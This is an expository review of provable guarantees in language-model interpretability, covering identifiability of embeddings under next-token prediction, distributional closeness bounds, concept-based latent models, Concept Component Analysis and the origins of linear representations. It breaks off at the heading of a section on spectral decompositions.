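# Provable guarantees for interpreting the internal representations of language models

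## What a guarantee about a representation says

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. To get from the text to the probabilities, it computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. Most interpretability methods are experimental. A researcher proposes that some pattern of numbers encodes, say, the language of the text, and then tests how well the pattern predicts that language. In a smaller body of work, researchers prove theorems. They assume conditions on the model, the data or the method, and derive a property of the internal numbers or of what the method extracts from them.

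### From a context to a probability

The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Each layer updates the vector at every position with information from earlier positions, and the vector that a given layer holds at a given position is an activation. After the last layer, the activation at the final position serves as the embedding of the whole context. The model also stores one vector for every token that could come next, the unembedding of that token. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, write the step from these vectors to a probability as

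$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}$$

where $f(x)$ is the embedding of the context $x$ and $g(y)$ the unembedding of the token $y$. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results.

Suppose that vectors have two entries and that the context "The capital of France is" has the embedding (2, 1). The only possible next tokens are "Paris" with unembedding (1, 1), "Lyon" with (1, 0) and "the" with (0, 1). Their dot products with the embedding are 3, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 30.2, so the model gives "Paris" a probability of 67%, "Lyon" 24% and "the" 9%. Real models do the same calculation with vectors of thousands of entries and vocabularies of many thousands of tokens.

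### Concepts and the tools for finding them

In this literature, a concept is a property of the text, such as its language or tense, that a method is meant to find in the activations. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions, with one or a few directions per concept. Each weight gives the strength of a concept in that context.

Superposition is the storage of more concepts than an activation has entries. It can work when any one text involves few of the concepts, but the directions that represent them overlap, so a linear method may not recover a concept even if it was stored linearly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much larger activations must be for a linear method to work. With a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once, a nonlinear method needs activations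 of about 920 entries to recover the active ones, and a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical model's activations have 4,096. These estimates set the constants in the underlying bounds to one, so they can't be used as thresholds for a real model. The growth rates are more reliable. The number of entries needed grows roughly with the square of the number of active concepts for a linear method, and roughly in proportion to that number for a nonlinear one.

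A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations, for instance from French and English sentences. Its accuracy on new sentences measures how well it can predict the concept, in this case the language, from the activation.

A spectral decomposition splits a matrix, such as a table of activations with one row per token, into eigenvectors or singular vectors, without needing labels. Principal component analysis, the best-known case, ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. These directions are perpendicular, so they cannot outnumber the entries in an activation, and superposed concepts cannot each have their own direction.

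A dictionary doesn't have that limit. It lists candidate directions, usually many more than the activation has entries, and a sparse code is a small set of non-zero weights that rebuilds one activation from those directions. For example, if the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (1, 1) can be written as either the third direction alone or the sum of the first two. Limiting the code to one non-zero weight rules out the sum, while a limit of two permits both.

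A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a dictionary and an encoder, which computes a sparse code for any activation in a single pass. Training rewards rebuilding the activation accurately from a code with few non-zero entries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 directions on activations of 2,304 entries from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Researchers call each entry of the code a feature and usually name it by reading the texts in which it is active.

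### Why good scores are weak evidence

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a then-standard analysis. The analysis found spots in the brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of spots tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs a similar test on BERT, an early language model, with random weights, so that it had learned nothing. Across 300 film-review sentences, some directions in the activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment with better than trivial accuracy. A random network probably preserves enough information about its input words for a probe to use. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the stray correlations. Other false findings survive the correction because they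 are well above chance, and they look small only when compared with the result for a random network.

SAE features have a similar weakness. One common score, automated interpretability, has a language model describe a feature in words and then measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs trained on randomised versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, scored close to those trained on the trained versions in many settings. Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and instead held the SAE's directions or its activation patterns at or near random values. The resulting SAE scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. They also tested four SAE designs on artificial data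 containing true directions they had planted. Three designs explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the directions, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%. The features of a trained SAE may still be meaningful, but the usual scores would look much the same if they were not.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. The estimate may be noisy, the best explanation of the permitted form may fit badly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the measured quantity may differ from the one in the claim. More data helps with noise but does little for the other three problems, where theorems can help.

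### Identifiability

Statistics has a precise treatment of explanations that fit equally well. Let a family of models have parameters $\theta$, and let $p_\theta$ be the distribution that a model with those parameters produces. The family is identifiable up to an equivalence relation $\sim$ if

$$p_\theta = p_{\theta'} \;\Longrightarrow\; \theta \sim \theta'$$

If two sets of parameters produce the same distribution, they are equivalent. The equivalence relation defines which differences count as harmless, and an equivalence class is a set of parameters that differ only in those ways. Data can be used to identify a class, but not a particular member of it.

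The three-token model shows why there has to be some such relation. If we replace every embedding $(a, b)$ by $(a+b, b)$ and every unembedding $(c, d)$ by $(c, d-c)$, the context moves to (3, 1), "Paris" to (1, 0) and "Lyon" to (1, −1), while "the" stays at (0, 1). The dot products are still 3, 2 and 1, so every probability stays the same. But the first entry of the embedding is now the sum of two quantities that were separate entries in the original model. Any invertible matrix can be applied to the embeddings without changing the probabilities, provided that the unembeddings undergo the matching inverse change. Earlier theorems, which Marconato and colleagues extend, show that if the vectors are varied enough, the embeddings of two models with the same probabilities can differ only by an invertible linear change of this kind.

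How much that freedom matters depends on the purpose. A straight boundary between French and English embeddings becomes another straight boundary, so a probe works equally well in both versions of the model. But the claim that one particular entry encodes French does not carry over. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) similarly matches equivalence classes to tasks: classification still works after any linear change plus a shift, whereas editing a stored piece of knowledge requires the individual entries to agree.

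The definition also applies to extracted concepts. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an example in which the activation takes two values, u and v, with equal probability. Two models could explain this. In the first, concept a occurs with probability 3/4 and concept b with probability 1/4, where a produces u with probability 2/3 and v with probability 1/3, and b always produces v. In the second, concepts c and d occur equally often, c always produces u, and d always produces v. When the activation is v, a and b are equally likely under the first model, while d is certain under the second. Both models predict the same distribution of activations, so no amount of activation data can determine which is correct.

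### Stability, recovery and use

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, separate two properties that researchers often run together. Stability, which they call statistical identifiability, concerns any two solutions $\theta$ and $\theta'$ that minimise the same training loss on unlimited data. Their representations must agree up to an allowed change $h$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$:

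$$\lVert f_\theta - h \circ f_{\theta'} \rVert \le \epsilon$$

Recovery, or structural identifiability, compares a solution with the hidden variables $u$ that generated the data, and requires $\lVert h \circ f_\theta - u \rVert \le \epsilon$. A solution can be stable without meeting this requirement. For example, with enough data from a curve, everyone who fits a straight line gets the same slope, but the curve has no single slope to recover.

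*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) adopts stability as its definition for SAEs, meaning that independent training runs should yield nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign. Researchers can measure stability by training twice, but they can't measure recovery on a real language model because no one has a list of the true concepts. Stability is still worth measuring because if runs produce widely different results, at least one has failed to recover the true concepts, although runs with similar results may all have failed too.

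A model can represent a concept without using it. For example, we could add an entry to the three-token model's embedding that is 1 for contexts in the past tense and 0 for all others, and add a 0 in the same position to every unembedding. A probe could then read the tense without error, but the new entry would have no effect on the model's output probabilities.

Joshi and colleagues describe the difference using Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. On the first rung, association, researchers can use a probe to test whether a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses a request. On the second, intervention, they change those activations and measure whether the refusal rate changes. On the third, counterfactuals, they ask whether the change would have stopped one particular harmful answer. Evidence from a lower rung does not settle a question on a higher one. In a pilot study,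 Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They judged the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", so the figure may reflect loose wording as much as mistaken belief.

### Kinds of guarantee

Every theorem in this area is conditional, and how useful it is for a real model depends on its conditions. Interpretability papers seldom list their conditions. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence determines the answer. The sample was small and hand-picked, but two human coders also found no such section in a set of 30 papers.

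A uniqueness guarantee formalises stability by stating that all solutions with the same fit agree up to a given class of transformations. For next-token predictors, the theorems assume that two models give identical probabilities and that their vectors span the whole space. Researchers can check the spanning condition with linear algebra, but identical probabilities are an idealisation that separately trained models will not match exactly. To extend the guarantee to the activations of earlier layers, Nelson and colleagues, in their work on the two forms of identifiability, also assume that the remaining layers do not distort distances much. They concede that this is hard to test, so they test its consequences instead. For sparse codes, uniqueness follows from the restricted isometry property, a condition on the dictionary that is infeasible to verify in full. The SAE paper by Nelson and colleagues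 uses a weaker version that can be measured on a trained SAE.

Recovery guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data were generated: concepts exist, they combine into activations in a specified way, and they vary in enough combinations. If these assumptions hold, the method finds the concepts themselves, usually up to order and scale. Researchers can build artificial data that meet the assumptions, but they do not know the generating process in a real model. They can still check for some violations. For example, Joshi and colleagues study sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method cannot recover them separately, and a researcher with labels for both can spot the problem in advance.

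In removal, the researcher starts with a known concept and edits the representation until no linear predictor can predict the concept better than a constant can, a property known as linear guardedness. The guarantee assumes that the labelled data used for the edit resemble the text on which the model will later run, which can be tested with a fresh labelled sample. A nonlinear predictor may still recover the concept, and the model's later layers may too, since they are nonlinear.

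Other guarantees link an explanation to the model's output. In the strictest form, researchers use the weights to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy on a stated set of inputs, and use the explanation to shorten the calculation. The proof's premises are the weights and the inputs, which can both be inspected. But the calculation can grow too large, or the bound can fall far below the true accuracy. Experiments that alter activations link explanation and output more loosely. As Joshi and colleagues point out, they can establish that a component is sufficient to shift the output on average over the tested prompts, but another component might do so equally well.

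Controlling statistical error limits how often a procedure misleads over repeated samples. A researcher who tests 10,000 neurons for a connection with sentiment at the 5% level should expect 500 false hits if no connection exists. Dividing the threshold by 10,000, the Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of even one false hit at or below 5%. The correction assumes that each test is valid on its own, which usually requires independent examples, and researchers have some control over that when they collect the text. Choosing the null hypothesis, the account a researcher tries to reject, is harder. Since a random network can beat chance, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for using random networks as the comparison. Control tasks, in which a probe learns arbitrary labels, are another option. Much of the method for screening thousands of neurons has yet to be developed, and *High-Dimensional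 Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, lists multiple-testing frameworks among the contributions statisticians could still make.

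## Theorems on what next-token prediction fixes

In the previous section, a linear change to the vectors of the three-token model left its probabilities intact. In general, $p(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$, and an invertible matrix $A$ can multiply every embedding if $A^{-\top}$, the inverse of $A$ with its rows and columns swapped, multiplies every unembedding:

$$(A f(x))\cdot(A^{-\top} g(y)) = f(x)^\top A^\top A^{-\top} g(y) = f(x)\cdot g(y)$$

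The embedding (1, 2) and the unembedding (3, 1) have dot product 5. If $A$ doubles the first entry and halves the second, the embedding becomes (2, 1), the unembedding becomes (1.5, 2), and the dot product is still 5. But the angles between embeddings change. A second context with embedding (2, −1) is at a right angle to the first. $A$ maps it to (4, −0.5), which is at an angle of about 34 degrees to (2, 1).

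The probabilities therefore do not determine lengths, the perpendicular directions that principal component analysis finds, or the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which researchers often use to measure how similarly a model treats two texts. Parallel lines do remain parallel, because $A$ transforms both in the same way.

Adding one fixed vector $v$ to every unembedding also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, because it changes all the dot products in a context by the same amount, $f(x)\cdot v$, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The theorems therefore usually work with differences from a reference token $y_0$, written $g_0(y) = g(y) - g(y_0)$.

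### When two models give the same probabilities

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models agree on every probability and their unembeddings are diverse enough, then their embeddings satisfy $f'(x) = A f(x)$ with the same matrix $A$ for every context $x$. For embeddings with $d$ entries, the diversity condition requires $d$ linearly independent differences between unembeddings in each model, which takes at least $d+1$ tokens.

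The proof rests on the log-ratio of two probabilities, in which the normalising sum cancels:

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot g_0(y)$$

Each token gives one linear equation for the embedding, and $d$ independent equations have a single solution. In the three-token model from the previous section, with "the" as the reference token, the differences are (1, 0) for "Paris" and (1, −1) for "Lyon", and the log-ratios are 2 and 1, so the embedding must be (2, 1). In the altered version of that model, the log-ratios are the same but the differences are (1, −1) and (1, −2), so the embedding must be (3, 1). If we stack the differences as columns of a matrix $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second, then $L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)$. Inverting $L'^\top$ gives $f'(x) = L'^{-\top}L^\top f(x)$, where the matrix $L'^{-\top}L^\top$ does not depend on the context.

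The diversity condition is plausible for language models. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of entries in each embedding. Roeder and colleagues add that randomly initialised weights have zero probability of being exactly dependent, but this argument does not rule out near dependence. If the differences almost fit into a smaller subspace, $L'^{-\top}$ has very large entries, and a tiny difference in probabilities can become a large difference in embeddings.

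To test this, they trained two small word-prediction models on the same corpus, then fitted a linear map between the models' two-dimensional representations. The map brought one set of points close to the other. They also report that the match improves with more data, larger networks and longer training. The theorem guarantees uniqueness and doesn't involve concepts, so it would hold equally for a model trained on random strings.

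### Models of different sizes

Developers choose different embedding sizes, and the theorem does not cover models that differ in size. Marconato and colleagues remove that restriction along with the diversity condition. They start by isolating the part of each vector that affects the probabilities. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the subspace that the embeddings span and $\mathcal{G}$ the subspace that the unembedding differences span, and let $P_\mathcal{F}$ and $P_\mathcal{G}$ be the matrices that project perpendicularly onto them. Projecting a vector onto a subspace that already contains it changes nothing, so

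$$f(x)\cdot g_0(y) = f(x)^\top P_\mathcal{F} P_\mathcal{G}\, g_0(y)$$

The probabilities depend on the product $P_\mathcal{F}P_\mathcal{G}$. The part of the embeddings that affects the probabilities lies in the product's range, $\mathcal{M}$. The part of the unembedding differences that affects them lies in $\mathcal{N}$, the subspace perpendicular to everything the product sends to zero. $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{N}$ have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity.

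Their first example has three perpendicular unit vectors, with $\mathcal{F}$ spanned by $e_1$ and $e_2$, and $\mathcal{G}$ by $e_1$ and $e_3$. The paper prints $P_\mathcal{G}$ as $e_2e_2^\top + e_3e_3^\top$, which is a misprint, since that matrix projects onto the span of $e_2$ and $e_3$. With the correct projector,

$$P_\mathcal{F}P_\mathcal{G} = (e_1e_1^\top + e_2e_2^\top)(e_1e_1^\top + e_3e_3^\top) = e_1e_1^\top$$

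and both $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{N}$ are the line through $e_1$, as the paper concludes. In coordinates, an embedding has the form $(a, b, 0)$, an unembedding difference has the form $(c, 0, h)$, and their dot product is $ac$. The vectors have three entries, but the effective complexity is one. A model with one-entry vectors $a$ and $c$ would give the same probabilities. Meanwhile $b$ can vary with the context in any way, however nonlinear, without affecting a single prediction. The tense entry added to the three-token model in the previous section was of this kind.

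$\mathcal{M}$ is the intersection of $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{G}$ only when the two projections give the same result in either order. For example, if $\mathcal{F}$ is the line spanned by (1, 0) and $\mathcal{G}$ is the line spanned by (1, 1), they share only the zero vector, but an embedding $(a, 0)$ and a difference $(c, c)$ still have the dot product $ac$.

Two models are extended-linearly equivalent if they have the same effective complexity and a matching pair of linear maps, $A$ and $B$, connects the parts that matter:

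$$P_\mathcal{M} f(x) = A\, P_{\tilde{\mathcal{M}}} \tilde f(x), \qquad P_\mathcal{N}\, g_0(y) = B\, P_{\tilde{\mathcal{N}}}\, \tilde g_0(y)$$

Marconato and colleagues prove that two next-token predictors with the same vocabulary give the same probabilities if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent. A model's effective complexity therefore depends only on the probabilities it gives. It equals the rank of a matrix of log-ratios with one row per context and one column per token.

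### Linear properties that all equivalent models share

The equivalence makes it possible to work out which linear findings about one model must hold for every model with the same probabilities. Suppose a researcher appends a question $q$, such as "Is the text written in English?", to a text $s$. Marconato and colleagues say that a model represents $q$ linearly if a fixed matrix $A_q$ and vector $a_q$ can predict the relevant part of the new embedding from the old one:

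$$P_\Gamma f(s \frown q) = P_\Gamma\,(A_q f(s) + a_q) \quad \text{for every text } s$$

Here $s \frown q$ is the text followed by the question, and $\Gamma$ is a subspace that contains the difference between the unembeddings of the possible answers, "yes" and "no". When the equation holds, a linear probe on $f(s)$ gives exactly the odds of "yes" against "no" that the model would assign after the question.

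The "all or none" theorem also requires that $\Gamma$ lie within $\mathcal{N}$ and that the directions of $f(s)$ that the prediction uses lie within $\mathcal{M}$. Then either every model with these probabilities represents the question linearly, or none does. Under the diversity condition, both requirements hold because $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{N}$ fill the whole space.

The guaranteed probe predicts the model's own answer, which may be wrong. If the model misclassifies Dutch text as English, the probe will too. The theorem also gives no reason to expect a model to represent any question linearly. It requires the equation to hold exactly for every possible text, but experiments can only show that it holds approximately on a sample.

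Parallel differences carry over less well. A well-known finding is that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest". Within $\mathcal{N}$, two such differences are parallel exactly when the log-ratios of the two word pairs are proportional in every context:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{easy} \mid s)}{p(\text{easiest} \mid s)} = \beta\,\log\frac{p(\text{lucky} \mid s)}{p(\text{luckiest} \mid s)}$$

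A researcher could test this from a model's outputs alone. Outside $\mathcal{N}$, however, equivalent models can distort the vectors without limit. Marconato and colleagues are surprised that published plots made with principal component analysis show parallel differences. Large distortions would dominate the variance and hide these differences. They suggest that trained models may satisfy the diversity condition, or that the architecture or training algorithm may favour models with little distortion.

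### When the probabilities are only close

Separately trained models never agree exactly. Their embedding size limits the distributions they can express, and the exponential gives some probability to every string, including strings that no one would write. The usual measure of how far two models disagree is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over contexts of

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p'(y \mid x)}$$

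In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved that two models can have next-token distributions with arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have embeddings that are far from any linear relation.

The construction starts with a model whose unembeddings all have the same length but point in different directions. The embedding of each context lies closest to the unembedding of its most likely token. A second model swaps the unembeddings among the tokens and moves the embeddings to match. Each context keeps its most likely token, but the clusters of embeddings have different neighbours. As the unembeddings get longer, both models assign almost all probability to the same token in each context, so the divergence between their predictions falls towards zero, while the embeddings stay where they were. In a simulation,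 increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the two models' embeddings, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation, never rose above 0.001.

The divergence stays small despite the difference because it weights each log-ratio by a probability. Suppose two image classifiers both give "cat" almost all the probability for a picture. One gives "dog" a probability of one in a million and "truck" one in a billion, and the other swaps these two values. Log-ratios determine the embedding, and the classifiers' log-ratios of "dog" to "truck" differ by about 14. But the swap adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence.

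The same construction gives pairs of models with almost no training loss and unrelated embeddings, provided each input in the data has only one label. A training corpus nearly meets this condition because most long contexts occur in it only once, even though many continuations are usually possible. But a language model would have to memorise the corpus to reach such a low loss, which limits how directly the result applies.

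Nielsen and colleagues then define the log-likelihood variance distance, which gives unlikely tokens their full weight. It rescales each model's log-probabilities by how much the token's log-ratio varies between contexts. It then measures how much the gap between the two models varies, and takes the largest value over the tokens. A similar calculation swaps the roles of tokens and contexts, and two extra terms with a tiny weight make the result a metric. If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of the embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2d\epsilon$.

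This bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2d)$. That threshold is 0.25 for embeddings with two entries, but about 0.00012 for embeddings with 4,096. The distance also takes a maximum over all but one of the tokens, so a single rare token on which the two language models disagree could make it large.

One test of the idea used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and networks whose embeddings had two entries. Two training runs reached similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but arranged the classes differently. The cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run, and between the automobiles and the horses in the other. The canonical correlation between the two runs' embeddings was 0.55. This shows that models with similar losses can have different embeddings, but not that models with similar probabilities can, because the KL divergence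 between the runs was large, about 1.1, and their distance was too great for the bound to apply. Two entries are also unusually few for ten classes.

In a second experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to classify points in a plane by their angle. They trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with more than 90% accuracy. Wider networks were closer to each other under the new distance and had more similar embeddings. Smaller distances accompanied more similar embeddings even where the bound was uninformative, so a tighter theorem may be possible.

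A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, proves a similar guarantee for a distance based on logits, the dot products before normalisation. If no probability falls below a fixed minimum, the KL divergence also bounds this distance, but too loosely to be useful in practice. This matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to copy the outputs of a teacher network. A student trained with KL divergence can match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. In tests on synthetic and image data, students trained with the logit distance preserved these concepts better.

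### Concepts as hidden causes of the text

Even exact agreement between models does not show that their embeddings contain human concepts. For that, a theorem needs assumptions about how concepts give rise to text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a hidden combination of discrete concepts $c$ generates both the context and the next token:

$$p(x, y) = \sum_c p(c)\,p(x \mid c)\,p(y \mid c)$$

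It is a strong assumption that the context gives no further information about the next token once the concepts are known. For example, the word after "To be or not to" depends on the exact wording of a famous line, so that line would have to be one of the concepts. The mathematics doesn't require the concepts to be ones a person would recognise.

The assumption implies an identity for every combination of concepts that has non-zero probability:

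$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid c) + \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x, y)$$

Liu and colleagues average this over combinations, weighting each by $p(c \mid y)$, and subtract the same expression for a reference token. The left side becomes $f(x)\cdot g_0(y)$. With $d$ tokens that satisfy the diversity condition, they can solve for the embedding:

$$f(x) = L^{-\top} D\,[\log p(c_i \mid x)]_i + b - r(x)$$

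As before, $L$ contains the unembedding differences. The entries of $D$ are the differences $p(c_i \mid y_j) - p(c_i \mid y_0)$, $b$ is constant, and $r(x)$ collects the terms with $\log p(c \mid x, y)$. If $r(x)$ is negligible, the embedding is a linear mixture of the log-posteriors $\log p(c_i \mid x)$ of the combinations given the context. This would explain concept directions, because changing one concept would move the embedding along a fixed direction, and linear probes, because a linear function of the embedding could recover that concept's log-odds.

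Three conditions are meant to make $r(x)$ negligible. The context and the next token together must almost determine the concepts. The tokens used in the calculation must have similar $p(c \mid y)$. For a given context, switching between these tokens must barely change the probability of any combination of concepts.

For concept directions and probes, Liu and colleagues need a stronger form of the first condition, in which the context alone almost determines the concepts. Real contexts often don't. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" leaves the ruler's gender open until the next word. The condition also applies to all the concepts jointly. If 100 concepts are independent given the context and the most likely value of each has a probability of 99%, the most likely combination has a probability of only 37%.

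The second condition requires the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, to shrink to zero as the concepts become better determined. But those differences are the entries of $D$, so the condition also drives the linear term's coefficients to zero. The proof shows that the remainder becomes small, but not that it becomes small compared with the linear term, which the claim about real embeddings requires.

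The condition also excludes some of the most informative tokens, because it requires tokens to be nearly interchangeable as evidence about concepts. If "delighted" comes from positive text 95% of the time and "furious" 5% of the time, their total variation distance with respect to sentiment is 0.9. That is too large for the theorem to apply, even though such a pair would be the obvious choice for finding a sentiment direction.

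Liu and colleagues simulated binary concepts with random dependencies between them. Linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately when there were more observed variables for the same number of concepts. This fits the theorem, since more observed variables determine the concepts better, although most other theories would probably predict the same improvement.

They also tested trained models, including Llama-2 and Pythia, on 27 counterfactual pairs, which are texts that differ in one concept. For each pair, they computed the difference between the embeddings and trained a linear classifier to separate the two texts. Each difference aligned with the weights of its own pair's classifier and much less with those of the others, as the theorem predicts. This is weak evidence, because the classifiers and the differences came from the same pairs. A regularised linear classifier trained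 on only two points always has weights along the difference between them, and unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. Many representations would therefore pass the test whether or not they contain log-posteriors.

### Concept Component Analysis

A mixture of log-posteriors would still need to be separated into individual concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this, ConCA. Its version of the theorem uses separate concepts instead of combinations, which greatly reduces the number of unknowns. Twenty binary concepts have over a million combinations but only 40 individual values. But the theorem assumes outright that the entropy of the concepts given the context, a measure of the remaining uncertainty, is close to zero. It also keeps the total variation condition, with the same effect on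 the coefficients.

Even so, many sets of concepts could produce the same embeddings, so ConCA looks for a sparse solution and relies on the theory of sparse dictionaries for its uniqueness. ConCA is built like an SAE but applies the sparsity penalty differently. In an SAE, a value of zero means that a feature is inactive, whereas a log-posterior of zero means that a concept has a probability of one. ConCA therefore penalises an approximate exponential of each value, which stands in for the probability. It also replaces the encoder's usual nonlinear activation function with a normalisation step.

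The sparsity assumption is hard to reconcile with the theorem. The probabilities of a concept's values add up to one, so if a context determines the values of 20 binary concepts, 20 of the 40 posteriors are close to one, and half of the entries are active. Sparsity is more plausible if the method learns one entry per concept, indicating whether it is present, and most concepts are absent, but the theorem does not guarantee that form.

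Liu and colleagues trained ConCA on 200 million tokens of text, using embeddings from three sizes of Pythia and from small Gemma and Qwen models. To score the extracted features, they trained a linear probe for each of the 27 concepts and correlated the features with the probe's estimate of the log-posterior. The best version of ConCA reached correlations of about 0.70–0.80, while three types of SAE reached about 0.60–0.70. One of those SAEs reconstructed the embeddings more accurately than ConCA.

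The probes stand in for the true concepts here, and the argument that they estimate log-posteriors relies on the same theorem. If the theorem does not hold for these models, a higher correlation means only that ConCA agrees better with linear probes. Another test avoids this problem by training classifiers on the extracted features, with 4 to 128 examples, across 113 labelled datasets. ConCA often did better than the SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. On eight datasets whose test examples differed systematically from the training examples, ConCA did better in nearly every case.

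### Why gradient descent might favour linear directions

The theorems so far describe a finished model, however it was trained. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, look for part of the explanation in training. This could help show why the parallel differences appear more widely than equal probabilities alone would require.

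In this model, concepts are binary, and a context fixes some of them and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next token could be "king" or "queen". This is more realistic than assuming that the context fixes every concept. But the model also assumes that each token reveals the value of every concept, which common words such as "the" clearly do not.

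Their first result assumes that, in every context that leaves a concept open, the concept's log-odds don't depend on the values of the other concepts. The unembedding differences for that concept are then parallel, at least within the subspace that those contexts span. This result doesn't involve gradient descent. Independent concepts satisfy the assumption, but concepts in real text are often correlated.

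The second result covers cases where the condition fails. Jiang and colleagues take two contexts, one that fixes a concept at 1 and one that fixes it at 0, with embeddings $f_1$ and $f_0$. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the unembeddings of two tokens that differ only in this concept, such as "king" and "queen". The wrong token has zero probability in each context, so training tries to make $\Delta\cdot f_1$ as large as possible and $\Delta\cdot f_0$ as negative as possible. They represent this with the loss

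$$\exp(-\Delta\cdot f_1) + \exp(\Delta\cdot f_0)$$

summed over all such token pairs. Every pair faces the same two embeddings. By a known result in optimisation theory, gradient descent on this loss turns $\Delta$ towards the direction that separates the two embeddings by the widest margin, provided that they can be separated. All the pairs therefore end up parallel.

For example, let $f_1$ be (1, 0) and $f_0$ be (0, −1). The loss for one pair is then $\exp(-\Delta_1) + \exp(-\Delta_2)$. With very small steps, an entry that starts at $s$ grows to $\log(t + e^s)$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. Suppose "king" minus "queen" starts at (3, 0) and "man" minus "woman" starts at (0, 3), so the two are at a right angle. At $t = 1{,}000$ they are about (6.93, 6.91) and (6.91, 6.93), which are almost parallel.

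This theorem holds the embeddings fixed, covers one concept and two contexts, and replaces the usual training loss with an exponential loss. It also treats embeddings as entries in a lookup table that can move independently, whereas a real model computes them with weights that all contexts share. Finally, it requires some tokens to be impossible in a given context, because training keeps pushing the vectors apart forever only when a token's probability is zero.

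A further theorem allows the embeddings to change during training too. If all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, which is nearly true of random vectors with many entries, $f_1 - f_0$ also becomes parallel to the unembedding differences. The predicted probabilities alone can't guarantee this alignment. For example, suppose an embedding difference and an unembedding difference are both (1, 1). Doubling the first entry and halving the second in every embedding, and doing the reverse in every unembedding, leaves all predictions unchanged. But the differences become (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), with a cosine similarity of only 0.47. In this simplified setting, the alignment comes from the starting point and gradient descent's updates.

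Jiang and colleagues trained models on artificial data with three to seven concepts and random dependencies. The unembedding differences for the same concept had average cosine similarities between 0.97 and 1.00, and they aligned almost as closely with the embedding differences. The researchers used the ordinary cross-entropy loss and did not start from perpendicular vectors, so those two simplifications do not seem essential. Results were similar with Adam instead of plain gradient descent.

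Jiang and colleagues also compared embeddings and unembeddings in Llama-2, using passages from French and Spanish books. The average difference between the embeddings of the French and Spanish passages aligned better with the unembedding differences for related language concepts than with those for unrelated concepts. The cosine similarities were well below those in the simulations. They attributed this to the complexity of real language and the possibility that some concepts need more than one direction.

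## Theorems on spectral decompositions

The theorems on next-token prediction suggest that concepts may correspond to directions in the embeddings, but they don't provide a way to find those directions without labels. Spectral decompositions are the oldest candidate methods for doing this. They can be computed exactly, the result is usually unique, and there are bounds on how much noise can change it. Whether the resulting directions correspond to concepts depends on further assumptions.

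### How the decompositions work

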